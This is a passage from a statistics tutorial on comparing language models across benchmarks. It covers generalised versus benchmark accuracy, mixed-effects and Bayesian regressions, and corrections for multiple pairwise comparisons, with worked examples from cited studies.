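The same choice arises for questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities that an accuracy figure can represent in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those. They tested 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test).

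The average score estimates both quantities, but with different uncertainty. Suppose a model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ, and the evaluator asks each of n questions K times. Then

variance for benchmark accuracy = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nK)

variance for generalised accuracy = variance of pᵢ / n + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (nK).

If model A from the 400-question example has a 90% chance of answering correctly on 200 questions and a 10% chance on the other 200, the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.09 and the variance of pᵢ is 0.16. With one answer per question, the standard error is 2.5 points for generalised accuracy, which matches the ordinary formula, and 1.5 points for benchmark accuracy. With ten answers per question, the standard errors fall to 2.1 and 0.5 points. Repeated answers reduce the error from the model's inconsistency on each question, but not the error from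 which questions happen to be in the test.

According to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. Suppose model B also has a 90% or 10% chance on every question. B has the 90% chance and A the 10% chance on 58 questions, the reverse is true on 43, and their chances are equal on the remaining 299. B is ahead by 0.8 × (58 − 43)/400 = 3 points. With ten answers per question, the standard error of this gap is 0.67 points for benchmark accuracy, so B is clearly better on these 400 questions. For generalised accuracy, the standard error is 2.1 points and p is 0.16, because another 400 questions could easily include more that favour A.

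The models in a study can also be a sample from a larger population. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) examines three language models that grade language learners' writing, using four prompts. The reliability of the grades is 0.98 if those three models are the whole grading instrument, and 0.93 if they stand for capable language models in general. According to the paper, the 0.98 figure supports only claims about those three models.

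To support a claim about new questions, a regression must treat the questions as random and also represent how much the gap between models varies from question to question. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, analysed 12 configurations of forecasting agents on 400 questions, with five trials each. Murphy prefers random question effects because they allow inference to new questions, but notes that in a balanced table they give the same estimates as fixed ones. The standard error of the gap between two configurations is also the same, because each question's difficulty cancels.

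Murphy's analysis of variance leaves that variation in the residual, together with the noise between trials, and gets F = 164.5 for differences between configurations. Even if the whole residual were variation of this kind, F would be about 31, so the configurations differ on questions like these. When two agents have similar scores, failing to model this variation separately could change the result of comparing them.

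### Do benchmarks resemble random samples?

Generalised accuracy assumes that the questions are a random sample, but they almost never are. Benchmark authors write or collect questions, discard some, and stop when they have enough. They could not have drawn the questions at random, because there is no list of "similar questions" to draw from.

One reply, in the spirit of Miller's imaginary pool, is to define the population as the questions the same authors would produce by repeating the same process. The interval then describes how much the score would change with another set of questions made in the same way, but it doesn't cover questions from a different source, such as real users.

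Murphy's sample of 400 questions came from two dates, chosen because many of their questions had resolved and because rival systems had submitted forecasts for them. Murphy later ran the agent on a larger pool, all 23,150 resolved entries from 14 dates. The agent scored about 72 on the sample and about 69 on the pool, on a scale where 50 is chance. Questions from prediction markets were 6.5 points easier in the sample, and questions about data series were 1.2 points harder. The 95% interval for the sample score was 71 to 76, which excludes the pool's score. Resampling the questions could not have revealed this bias, because every resample came from the same two dates.

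Murphy expects the bias to affect other methods in the same way, which would keep comparisons between methods valid. That is plausible, but it requires the gap between two methods to be about the same on easy and hard questions. In Murphy's results, the agent's lead over a rival, Cassi, was 1.7 points on market questions and 3.1 on data questions, so the lead depends on the mix of questions.

The mix of subjects matters in the same way. NIST found that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 models, so a version with less chemistry would produce higher scores. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so using such labels to balance a benchmark may not balance its difficulty for models.

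The choice of population also determines how much weight each domain gets. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that one model scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling the questions gives 78%, while weighting the two domains equally gives about 66%. Both averages are correct, but the pooled one describes a population made up mostly of reasoning questions.

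I would treat the width of an interval for generalised accuracy as a minimum, because it accounts for random variation in sampling the questions but not for bias in their selection. An interval for benchmark accuracy doesn't require the assumption that the questions are a random sample, but it applies only to the questions in the benchmark.

### Random slopes

A random intercept shifts all the scores on a dataset together. A random slope lets the difference between models vary from dataset to dataset. For A and B, code A as +½ and B as −½ and write

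score = overall mean + dataset intercept + (average gap + dataset slope) × code + seed noise.

The dataset slope is how much larger or smaller A's lead is on that dataset than on average. In the running example, its variance is 8. The regression with model-by-dataset intercepts represents the same variation with one intercept for A and one for B on each dataset. Each intercept has variance 4, and the difference between them has variance 8. When there are only two models, the two regressions are the same if the slope version assumes no correlation between intercepts and slopes.

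With six models, the version with random slopes, which lme4 writes as `(1 + model | dataset)`, estimates a variance for each model and a correlation for each pair, 21 numbers in total. The version with only random intercepts estimates two, because it assumes that the gap between models varies across datasets by the same amount for every pair. Slopes drop that assumption, but eight datasets are very few for estimating 21 numbers, and with one seed per model on each dataset, lme4 gives an error instead of fitting the regression.

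The random slope that matters is the one on the comparison being tested. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six language models rate moral dilemmas, either alone or after a discussion between copies of the same model. Ratings shifted by 0.31 after discussion, with a standard error of 0.046. They fitted three random-effects structures and kept the one that fit best, which had an intercept for each dilemma and a slope for how ratings drifted over repetitions. The effect of discussion was 0.59 on dilemmas about direct personal harm and not significant on impersonal ones, but none of the three structures let it vary between dilemmas, so comparing their fit could not show whether that slope was needed.

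The pooled regression also had no term for the language model, even though the effect ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1 to 1.65 for Gemma3. For a claim about language models in general, the six models are the independent units. A t-test on their estimates gives t = 5.5 and p = 0.003, so the main conclusion probably holds, but it is much less certain than one would infer from the original z-value of 6.81.

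### Should the regression include every possible slope?

Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily argued in 2013 that researchers should "keep it maximal". *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) paraphrases this as a rule that the regression should include an intercept for every grouping, a slope for every effect that varies within a group, and ideally all the correlations between them. Researchers simplify the model only if the software fails to converge. The rule aims to prevent false positives caused by leaving out a slope that is really there.

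Leaving out random slopes can greatly increase false positives, as the simulated experiment in Matuschek and colleagues' paper shows. Fifty people respond to 20 items under two conditions, which gives 2,000 response times with a noise standard deviation of 300 milliseconds. If the effect of the condition varies between people and between items with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds each, the true standard error of the average effect is 17 milliseconds. A regression with random intercepts only would estimate it at about 13.5, and its nominal 5% test would give a false positive about 12% of the time. If those two standard deviations are 120 milliseconds instead of 40, the rate is about 43%.

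Matuschek and colleagues object that the protection reduces power, the chance of detecting a real effect. When the slopes don't vary at all, even the correct regression detects the simulated 25-millisecond effect only about 46% of the time. The maximal regression does worse because it estimates slope variances that are really zero. These estimates can't go below zero, so they are too large on average and inflate the standard error. In the simulations, power fell as the regressions became more complex.

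They recommend starting with the maximal random-effects structure and removing terms until the fit gets significantly worse. They use a significance threshold of 0.2 because the usual 0.05 would favour simple structures too strongly. The Akaike information criterion, a common score that trades fit against complexity, corresponds to a threshold of about 0.157 when the two structures differ by one parameter. They report that this kind of selection gives more power without more false positives for typical psychological data.

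Using a significance test to decide whether to keep a random effect is less reliable when a benchmark has few datasets. Suppose A's lead over B varies between datasets with a variance of 0.4, and seed noise adds a variance of 2 to each paired difference. With eight datasets and five seeds, an F-test would fail to detect the variation between datasets about 65% of the time at the 0.05 level, and a little over a third of the time at 0.2. If the team then drops the random effect for dataset and pools the 40 differences, its 5% test for an average difference between A and B gives a false positive about 13% of the time.

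If a benchmark comparison makes a claim about new datasets, I think the regression should include variation across datasets in the tested gap between models, whatever a test of that variation shows. This reduces power somewhat, but otherwise the choice of independent unit would depend on a weak test. The case for selecting by fit is much stronger for other terms, such as separate variances for each model or correlations between slopes.

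The maximal rule often ends with a simple regression anyway. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) started from the maximal structure and removed slopes until the model converged, which left only intercepts. *Asymmetrical cross–linguistic semantic activation in Portuguese–English–Chinese trilinguals*, a word-recognition study, dropped all slopes because maximal structures gave singular fits with 24 items per translation direction. Having too little data to estimate a slope doesn't show that the slope is zero.

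### Few groups and variances estimated at zero

When the software estimates a random effect's variance as exactly zero, the regression behaves as if that random effect were absent. For A and B with a true between-dataset variance of 0.4, this would happen in about 18% of studies with eight datasets and five seeds. The regression then becomes the pooled test on 40 differences, and the reported standard error is too small. If the gap didn't vary between datasets, the estimate would be zero about 55% of the time, so a zero is only modest evidence of no variation.

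In the regressions of Keshmirian and colleagues, for example, adding an intercept for each repetition left the likelihood unchanged, which means the software estimated the variance of those intercepts at zero.

A team that gets a zero for the model-by-dataset term should report the t-test on the eight dataset averages instead.

### Predictors that vary only between groups

Suppose the team asks whether A's lead is larger on datasets with long texts. Each dataset has one value for text length, so the team has only eight data points, however many seeds or questions there are. The regression needs a term for differences in the lead between datasets that text length doesn't explain. Without it, the regression will treat the 40 differences as 40 independent pieces of evidence about text length.

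*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) shows how extreme the problem can be. The study measured how well the internal representations of seven language models predict brain activity in 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. It tested whether the prediction gets worse as a language's grammar becomes more distant from that of the language that dominated the model's training. For the English-dominant models, the coefficient was −0.41 with a standard error of 0.12, and the mixed-effects model gave p < 0.005.

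But grammatical distance has only three values, one per language. Guo and colleagues point out that this leaves about one degree of freedom, and that the ordinary p-value overstates the evidence because it is based on the number of people. They also ran a bootstrap that resampled whole languages, which gave a 95% interval from −0.78 to −0.09 and p = 0.031.

That correction is not enough, because the bootstrap has too few distinct samples to give a trustworthy p-value. Drawing three languages from three with replacement has only 27 equally likely outcomes. Six contain all three languages, and three contain a single language, which can't show any effect of distance. If the reported coefficient and standard error are accepted as they are, comparing their ratio with a t-distribution with one degree of freedom gives p = 0.18. Each language also came from a different research site, so differences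 between scanners could look like differences between languages. Guo and colleagues rightly call the result a descriptive pattern and say that confirming it would take at least ten languages.

Too few groups can also hide an effect. Boguraev and colleagues studied whether the mechanisms that language models use for grammar transfer between languages. They expected smaller models to show more transfer, found no significant effect of model size, and concluded that this refuted their hypothesis. With only four models, though, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 0.05 level, so the study could have detected only an almost perfect relationship. Most of the estimates went against the hypothesis, but four models provide only weak evidence.

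### Pass/fail scores

Individual answers are right or wrong, and a straight-line regression fits such data badly near 0% and 100%, where it can predict impossible accuracies. Logistic regression works on the log-odds instead. If p is the probability of a right answer, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which can take any value. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models on yes/no questions about 200 research papers with the regression

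log-odds = overall intercept + model effect + question effect + paper intercept.

The first three terms are fixed effects and the last is a random intercept, because the 200 papers represent a larger set of similar papers. There is no separate noise term, since an answer that is right with probability p already has variance p(1 − p).

*Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested models on conservation facts, with a random intercept for each species. On the task of naming a species' threat category, the baseline, Claude Sonnet 4, had log-odds of −1.059, which is a 26% chance of success on a typical species. GPT-4.1 had a coefficient of 0.62, so its odds were e^0.62 = 1.86 times as high and its chance of success was 39%. The same coefficient would raise a 90% chance to only 94%, so an odds ratio on its own doesn't give the difference in accuracy.

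The coefficient also depends on what else is in the regression. It compares the models on a single species or question, and the gap in log-odds shrinks when accuracy is averaged over questions of very different difficulty. If question difficulty has a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, a coefficient of 0.62 corresponds to a log-odds gap of about 0.40 in overall accuracy, close to what a logistic regression without question intercepts would estimate from the same data. To report accuracy, the analyst should convert the log-odds to probabilities for each question and then average them.

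In NIST's tests on GPQA-Diamond, logistic mixed-effects regression gave the narrowest intervals for generalised accuracy, followed by averages over repeated runs and then the simple average of one answer per question. The estimates were similar. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, and NIST limits the claim to regressions that fit the data well. The regression also separates variance between questions from variance between attempts at the same question. Models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and one about logical fallacies, but their answers varied more between attempts on the fallacies, so repeated runs would help more there.

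Other metrics need different distributions. *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026), which compares methods for predicting how long patients survive, uses a normal distribution for ranking accuracy and a gamma distribution for errors that are always positive and heavily skewed. For the regression that uses the normal distribution, the researchers checked that data simulated from the fitted model resembled the real scores.

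### Hierarchical Bayesian fitting

The regressions so far estimate a single best value for each variance. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution over the values that are plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. Averaging over the plausible values of a variance avoids the collapse to zero. HiBayES applies this approach to language-model evaluations. The analyst specifies the regression and its priors, checks that together they imply sensible scores, draws thousands of samples from the posterior, confirms that the sampling has converged, and reports intervals that contain 95% of the posterior probability.

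Luettgau and colleagues tested the framework on three cases, including a comparison of coding and reasoning. With thousands of questions, the conventional and Bayesian methods give nearly the same 95% intervals in that comparison. The conventional intervals are 44.2% to 49.8% for coding and 83.1% to 84.9% for reasoning, and the Bayesian ones are 44% to 49% and 83% to 85%. Luettgau and colleagues say that conventional standard errors are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals and encourage overconfidence, but they compare one standard error with a 95% interval.

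The second case compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on four benchmarks. The Bayesian regression and the t-tests both found GPT-4o ahead on the same two.

The third case shows a real gain. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, with about ten tries per task. Most of the time a model either passed every try or failed every try. A binomial regression assumes that all tries with the same predicted probability are independent, so it expects more results in between. The beta-binomial version gives each combination of model, task and reasoning setting its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution. This multiplies the variance of the number of passes in m tries by

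1 + (m − 1)/(φ + 1),

where a smaller φ means that probabilities vary more. This is the design effect again, with an intraclass correlation of 1/(φ + 1). For ten tries and φ = 1 the factor is 5.5. The beta-binomial version predicted the data better on an information criterion that estimates accuracy on new data. It is the counterpart of adding the model-by-dataset intercept to the six-model study, and the case for it is the same.

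Luettgau and colleagues did not simulate data with known answers, so they don't show how often their intervals contain the true value. Their claim of stable estimates from fewer than 20 data points also depends heavily on the prior. In the first case, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, while the two domains are 1.8 apart. This prior, which they call mildly informative, is too strong for data from two domains to outweigh, so the overall average looks more certain than two such different domains justify.

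They also conclude that two models perform equivalently if one model's interval lies completely inside the other's. This rule needs care, because a model tested on ten tasks might have an interval from 30% to 90%, which contains the interval of almost any other model. Under the rule, the two would count as equivalent even though there is too little data to tell.

### Clustered standard errors as an alternative

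The clustered standard error from the section on pseudo-replication assumes much less about the correlation inside each group than a mixed-effects model does. It doesn't require the gap between models to vary equally for every pair, or the analyst to specify a random slope. If the groups are datasets, it also accounts for correlation among everything nested within a dataset, such as seeds and passages. Clustering by dataset is therefore enough for a claim about the average gap across datasets, although HiBayES criticises clustered standard errors for not capturing all levels of the data at once.

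What the formula needs is many groups. For normally distributed gaps and groups of equal size, the usual multiplier of 1.96 gives these false-positive rates for a nominal 5% test:

| Number of groups | False positives |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 8 | 11% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 50 | 6% |

A benchmark with hundreds of passages is safe, and a study of three languages is not.

A mixed-effects model makes better use of a small number of groups when its assumptions hold, because all pairs of models share one noise estimate. It also handles crossed groupings more naturally. If a claim covers both new questions and new models, clustering by question alone ignores that a model's answers all depend on its general ability. The analyst has to cluster by both question and model, and needs many of each.

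## Correcting for many pairwise comparisons

With the right standard error, each p-value in the six-model study is valid on its own. But the study compares every pair of models, and K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 15 pairs for six models, 36 for nine and 190 for twenty. Shaffer notes in *Multiple Hypothesis Testing* that the chance of at least one false positive often rises sharply with the number of tests.

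That chance is the family-wise error rate, where the family is the set of tests over which the researcher wants to control errors. If m independent tests each have a 5% false-positive rate and no real differences exist, it equals 1 − 0.95^m. The textbook chapter *Multiple Comparisons* works this out for fifteen tests and gets 54%. Pairs that share a model are not independent, though, so the true rate for pairwise tests is lower:

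| Models | Pairs | False positives on average | Chance of at least one, if tests were independent | Actual chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 6 | 0.30 | 26% | 20% |
| 6 | 15 | 0.75 | 54% | 37% |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 90% | 63% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | over 99% | 92% |

(The last column assumes equally good models, normal noise and plenty of data.)

Mandujano Reyes ran 2,000 simulations in which four equally good models answered 400 shared questions. At least one of the six uncorrected pairwise tests was significant in 19.2% of runs (simulation error about ±0.9 points). A Bonferroni correction reduced this rate to 4.2%, and a single omnibus test gave a false positive in 5.2% of runs.

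The 19.2% is below the 26.5% expected of independent tests because gaps that share a model are correlated, so false positives cluster. There are still 0.3 false positives per run on average, but they fall in fewer runs. Mandujano Reyes attributes the correlation between tests partly to the 0.5 correlation between models' scores on a question, but shared question difficulty cancels in paired differences.

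### Bonferroni's correction

Bonferroni's method tests each of m hypotheses at the level 0.05/m. It relies on the union bound, which states that the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. If all m null hypotheses are true,

chance of at least one false positive ≤ m × (0.05/m) = 0.05.

If some null hypotheses are false, fewer tests can produce a false positive and the sum is smaller.

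The bound holds however the tests depend on each other. A run with three false positives counts three times in the sum but only once in the probability of at least one, so the sum can overestimate that probability but never underestimate it. Bonferroni therefore works for pairs that share models, questions or seeds, and it doesn't require estimating their correlations. However, it is stricter than necessary when tests are strongly correlated.

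For fifteen pairs the threshold is 0.05/15 = 0.0033. Equivalently, the analyst can multiply each p-value by fifteen, cap it at 1 and compare this adjusted p-value with 0.05. The Dunn–Šidák version solves 1 − (1 − a)^m = 0.05 for the threshold a, where m is the number of tests. For fifteen tests it gives 0.0034, so the choice between the two hardly matters.

In the six-model study, the correct standard error of a gap is 1.02 points with 35 degrees of freedom. An uncorrected test multiplies it by 2.03, and a Bonferroni-corrected test by 3.15. The pooled test on 40 differences has a standard error of 0.50. Applied to the six averages from the mixed-effects model, the four combinations give:

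| Standard error | Correction for 15 tests | Smallest significant gap | Significant pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (40 differences as independent) | No | 1.0 points | 12 |
| 0.50 | Yes | 1.5 points | 9 |
| 1.02 (datasets as independent units) | No | 2.1 points | 6 |
| 1.02 | Yes | 3.2 points | 2 |

The second row is the most likely to mislead readers, because researchers who report it can truthfully say that they corrected for multiple comparisons. If all six models were equally good, the corrected pooled test would still give at least one significant difference about 70% of the time.

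Correction also requires more data. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a given gap takes 2.11 times as many questions with Bonferroni over 40 pairs than without correction. The same formula gives 1.8 times as many for 15 pairs. The increase is modest because the multiplier for the standard error grows slowly with the number of tests.

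### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg by hand

Suppose a team compares a new model with five older ones and gets the p-values 0.004, 0.011, 0.032, 0.035 and 0.30. With the Bonferroni correction, the significance threshold is 0.05/5 = 0.01, so only the first is significant.

Holm's method also controls the family-wise error rate but relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
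2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That one and all larger ones are not significant.

Here 0.004 is below 0.01 and 0.011 is below 0.0125, but 0.032 is above 0.0167, so two results are significant.

Holm's method is valid under any dependence between the tests, for nearly the same reason as Bonferroni. Suppose three of the five null hypotheses are true. Before Holm's method wrongly rejects its first true null hypothesis, it can have rejected at most the two false ones, so at least three tests remain and the threshold is at most 0.05/3. A mistake therefore requires at least one of the three true null hypotheses to have a p-value below 0.05/3, and by the union bound the chance of that is at most 5%. Since Holm never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions,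 there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni for deciding which results are significant, although it does make matching confidence intervals easier to calculate.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls a different quantity, the false discovery rate. This is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. With m tests, the steps are:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
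2. Compare the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/m, which here gives 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold. That one and all smaller ones are significant.

The fourth p-value, 0.035, is below its threshold of 0.04, so four results are significant. The third, 0.032, is above its threshold of 0.03 but is still significant because the fourth, which is larger, is below its threshold.

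| p-value | Bonferroni-adjusted | Holm-adjusted | Benjamini–Hochberg-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| 0.032 | 0.160 | 0.096 | 0.044 |
| 0.035 | 0.175 | 0.096 | 0.044 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The ties come from the ordering rules. Holm multiplies 0.032 by 3 to get 0.096 and 0.035 by 2 to get 0.070. A larger p-value can't have a smaller adjusted value, so Holm raises the 0.070 to 0.096.

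The standard proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to have a specific form of positive dependence. All-pairs comparisons don't clearly meet this condition, since A − B and B − C contain B's noise with opposite signs. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence, but it divides the thresholds for m tests by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.3 for fifteen tests.

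Simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) suggest that the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method is safe for typical evaluation data. With 3 to 20 models compared on shared test items, it gave at least one false positive in roughly 3% of runs, averaged over the settings. When all models are equal, every significant result is false, so this figure is also the false discovery rate.

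### Tukey's method

Unlike Bonferroni and Holm, Tukey's method uses the fact that the fifteen gaps come from only six averages. If the six models are equally good, at least one pair is falsely significant exactly when the largest gap, between the highest and lowest averages, exceeds the threshold. Tukey's method therefore sets the threshold from how large that gap tends to be when all six models are equally good.

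Dividing that range by the estimated standard error of one average gives the studentized range. With six models and 35 degrees of freedom, it exceeds 4.26 5% of the time. In the six-model study, the standard error of one average, excluding variation in dataset difficulty, is √(4.2/8) = 0.72 points. The smallest significant gap is therefore 4.26 × 0.72 = 3.09 points, compared with 3.23 for Bonferroni.

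This small gain changes the result for two pairs, A–D and B–F, both with gaps of 3.1 points. They only just pass, so the evidence for a difference is best described as borderline under either method.

Tukey's guarantee is exact only if the table is balanced, the noise is normal, and the gap has the same variance for every pair. As Mandujano Reyes points out, software offers a Tukey adjustment for mixed-effects models on unbalanced data, but it is only approximate there, and Holm or Bonferroni is the safer choice. Equal variance is the doubtful condition in benchmark studies, as it is for the random-intercept model. A team can avoid the equal-variance assumption by running a separate t-test for each pair and applying Holm. With eight datasets, however, each test has only seven degrees of freedom, and the most extreme pair needs a gap of about 4.4 standard errors to be significant.

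Another way to use the structure is a refinement of Holm that Shaffer introduced in 1986. If one pair of models differs, the six models can't all be equal. At most five can be, so at most 10 of the 15 null hypotheses can still be true. After the first rejection the threshold is therefore 0.05/10 instead of 0.05/14. Applying all the methods to the same fifteen p-values gives:

| Method | Error rate controlled | Significant pairs |
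|---|---|---|
| No correction | Each test separately | A–F, A–E, A–D, B–F, A–C, C–F |
| Bonferroni, Holm | Family-wise | A–F, A–E |
| Shaffer, Tukey | Family-wise | A–F, A–E, A–D, B–F |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | False discovery | A–F, A–E, A–D, B–F |

With more test items, a team can estimate the correlation between tests from the data. The Romano–Wolf method shifts every gap to zero, resamples the items many times, and records the largest test statistic across all pairs each time. The 95th percentile of these values is the significance threshold. The method then drops the significant pairs and repeats the procedure on the rest. In Arawjo's simulations with 20 models and continuous scores, its family-wise error rate was 3.4%, closer to the permitted 5% than the 2.3% for Bonferroni and Holm.

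The gain in power was small. Averaged over all settings with continuous scores, the truly best model differed significantly from every other in 39% of runs with Bonferroni, 41% with Holm, 42% with Romano–Wolf and 46% with Benjamini–Hochberg. Arawjo recommends Romano–Wolf for 30 or more items and Shaffer's method for fewer, so a study of eight datasets would use Shaffer's.

### Why a significant omnibus test is not enough

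Fisher's least significant difference is an old shortcut that starts with an omnibus test. If the result is significant, the analyst tests every pair at 0.05 without further correction. This works when all models are equally good, because the omnibus test is then non-significant in 95% of studies and the analyst tests no pairs.

It also works for exactly three models, as Goeman and Solari explain in *Comparing three groups* (2020). If A equals B and A equals C, then B equals C, so if the three models are not all equal, at most one of the three pairwise null hypotheses can be true. A single true null hypothesis needs no correction.

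For three models, the shortcut is also more powerful than Tukey's method. Goeman and Solari give a made-up trial of a placebo and two doses of a medicine, with uncorrected pairwise p-values of 0.027, below 0.001 and 0.037. The omnibus test is significant, so the shortcut counts all three differences as significant. Tukey's method would adjust the first and last p-values to 0.068 and 0.092, leaving only the second difference significant.

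With four models, requiring a significant omnibus test before running uncorrected pairwise tests no longer controls the chance of a false positive. Suppose A is much worse than the others, and B, C and D are equally good. The omnibus test is almost certain to be significant because of A, and the three uncorrected tests among B, C and D then have a 12% chance of producing at least one false positive. With six models, one of them much worse than five equal ones, there are ten true null hypotheses. *Multiple Comparisons* cites a 1986 result by Hayter that the chance of at least one false positive can then reach about 29%.

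*Hidden Multiplicity in Multiway ANOVA* (2014) makes the same objection for experiments with several factors, where one real effect is enough to allow tests of all the others. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) adds that an experiment with a positive control, a treatment already known to work, will always pass the omnibus test. Similarly, a benchmark table that includes a weak baseline, such as a small model from several years ago, will nearly always pass, but this provides no evidence about differences among the top models, whose scores are close.

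The CBU statistics Wiki, a help site for researchers in Cambridge, describes a valid version of the shortcut called the Fisher–Hayter method. It requires a significant omnibus test and then uses Tukey's critical value for K − 1 models instead of K, which is slightly smaller. This is valid because at most K − 1 models can be equal once the omnibus null hypothesis is false. In the six-model study, the smallest significant gap falls from 3.09 points to 2.95.

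A pairwise difference can also be significant when the omnibus test is not. Suppose the best of six models were 1.65 points above the average, the worst 1.65 below, and the other four exactly at the average. The gap of 3.3 points would be significant under both Tukey and Bonferroni, but the omnibus test would give p = 0.09, because the four middle models dilute the difference. Bonferroni, Holm and Tukey control the family-wise error rate without an omnibus test, so requiring a significant omnibus result first can only lose real differences. Mandujano Reyes recommends the two-stage procedure with corrected pairs, which still controls the error rate but loses a little power.

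### Family-wise error or false discoveries

When readers will act on a study's claim that one model is better than another, a single false positive does harm, so the family-wise error rate is the right one to control. *Weighted k-Sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov, Cramer-von Mises, and Anderson-Darling Tests for Assessing Covariate Balance* (2026) recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for exploratory screening, where the investigator will check each flagged pair and can tolerate some false leads. In machine learning, a laboratory might screen two hundred training recipes this way and rerun the promising ones with new seeds.

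False-discovery control is a bad fit for leaderboards, although researchers do use it for them. The benchmark *APEX-Accounting* (2026) compares all 36 pairs of nine models on about 160 accounting tasks, and 34 pairs differ significantly after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. In each of the other two pairs, the models are neighbours in the ranking.

Most of those 36 comparisons are easy, since models far apart in the ranking clearly differ. Every easy rejection raises the threshold for the rest. The 34th smallest p-value only has to be below 0.05 × 34/36 = 0.047, so the closest pairs get almost no correction. This is consistent with controlling the false discovery rate, because two false positives among 34 results would be a small share. But the false positives would be concentrated among neighbouring pairs, which are the ones readers mostly care about. Three more neighbouring gaps in *APEX-Accounting*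 have adjusted p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and these deserve more caution than the label "significant" implies.

### Nine models on MMLU

Chandrahas's reanalysis of MMLU, a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, shows how much the choice can matter. The nine models range from 69.4% to 89.9% correct. Their answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas gave each model a made-up list of 14,042 results with the right proportion correct. Chandrahas then compared each pair of models with an unpaired permutation test, which shuffles the results between the two models many times and counts how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one.

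After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant: GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B (1.3 points), Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B (1.0) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o (0.8). All three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065 because Holm's method does not let a comparison's adjusted p-value fall below that of a comparison with a smaller raw p-value.

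The ordinary standard-error formula gives uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 for these three pairs. Without a correction, all eight gaps would be significant. All 36 pairs would also be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because even the largest p-value is below 0.05.

The reconstruction makes the test conservative because real models tend to miss the same questions. Chandrahas notes that a paired test on the real answers should find fewer non-significant gaps. If the models' scores had a correlation of 0.5, as in other comparisons of language models, the p-values of the three non-significant gaps would fall to about 0.002 or less, and all eight gaps would survive Holm's correction. But the test treats the questions as independent, although they come from 57 subjects, and the uncertainty would be larger for a claim about other subjects. "Three of eight" is therefore best read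 as the result for this reconstruction.

The five significant neighbouring gaps also share one adjusted p-value, 0.0036, but for another reason. A permutation test with B shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), because the observed arrangement counts as one of the possibilities. Bonferroni, or the first step of Holm, multiplies this minimum by the number of tests. With 36 tests, 9,999 shuffles would give 36/10,000 = 0.0036 when no shuffled gap is as large as the real one. The shared value therefore reflects the number of shuffles, and the evidence for a gap of 6.2 points is far stronger than 0.0036 suggests.

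With too few shuffles, no difference can be significant after correction. For 36 pairs and 199 shuffles, the smallest possible Bonferroni-adjusted p-value is 36/200 = 0.18. For 20 models, which make 190 pairs, and 999 shuffles, it is 190/1,000 = 0.19. The number of shuffles has to exceed the number of tests divided by 0.05, preferably by a factor of ten or more so that p-values near the threshold are stable.

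### What counts as the family

Every correction depends on the number of tests, so the analyst has to decide which tests to count. The analyst should make this decision before seeing the results, based on the claims the study will make.

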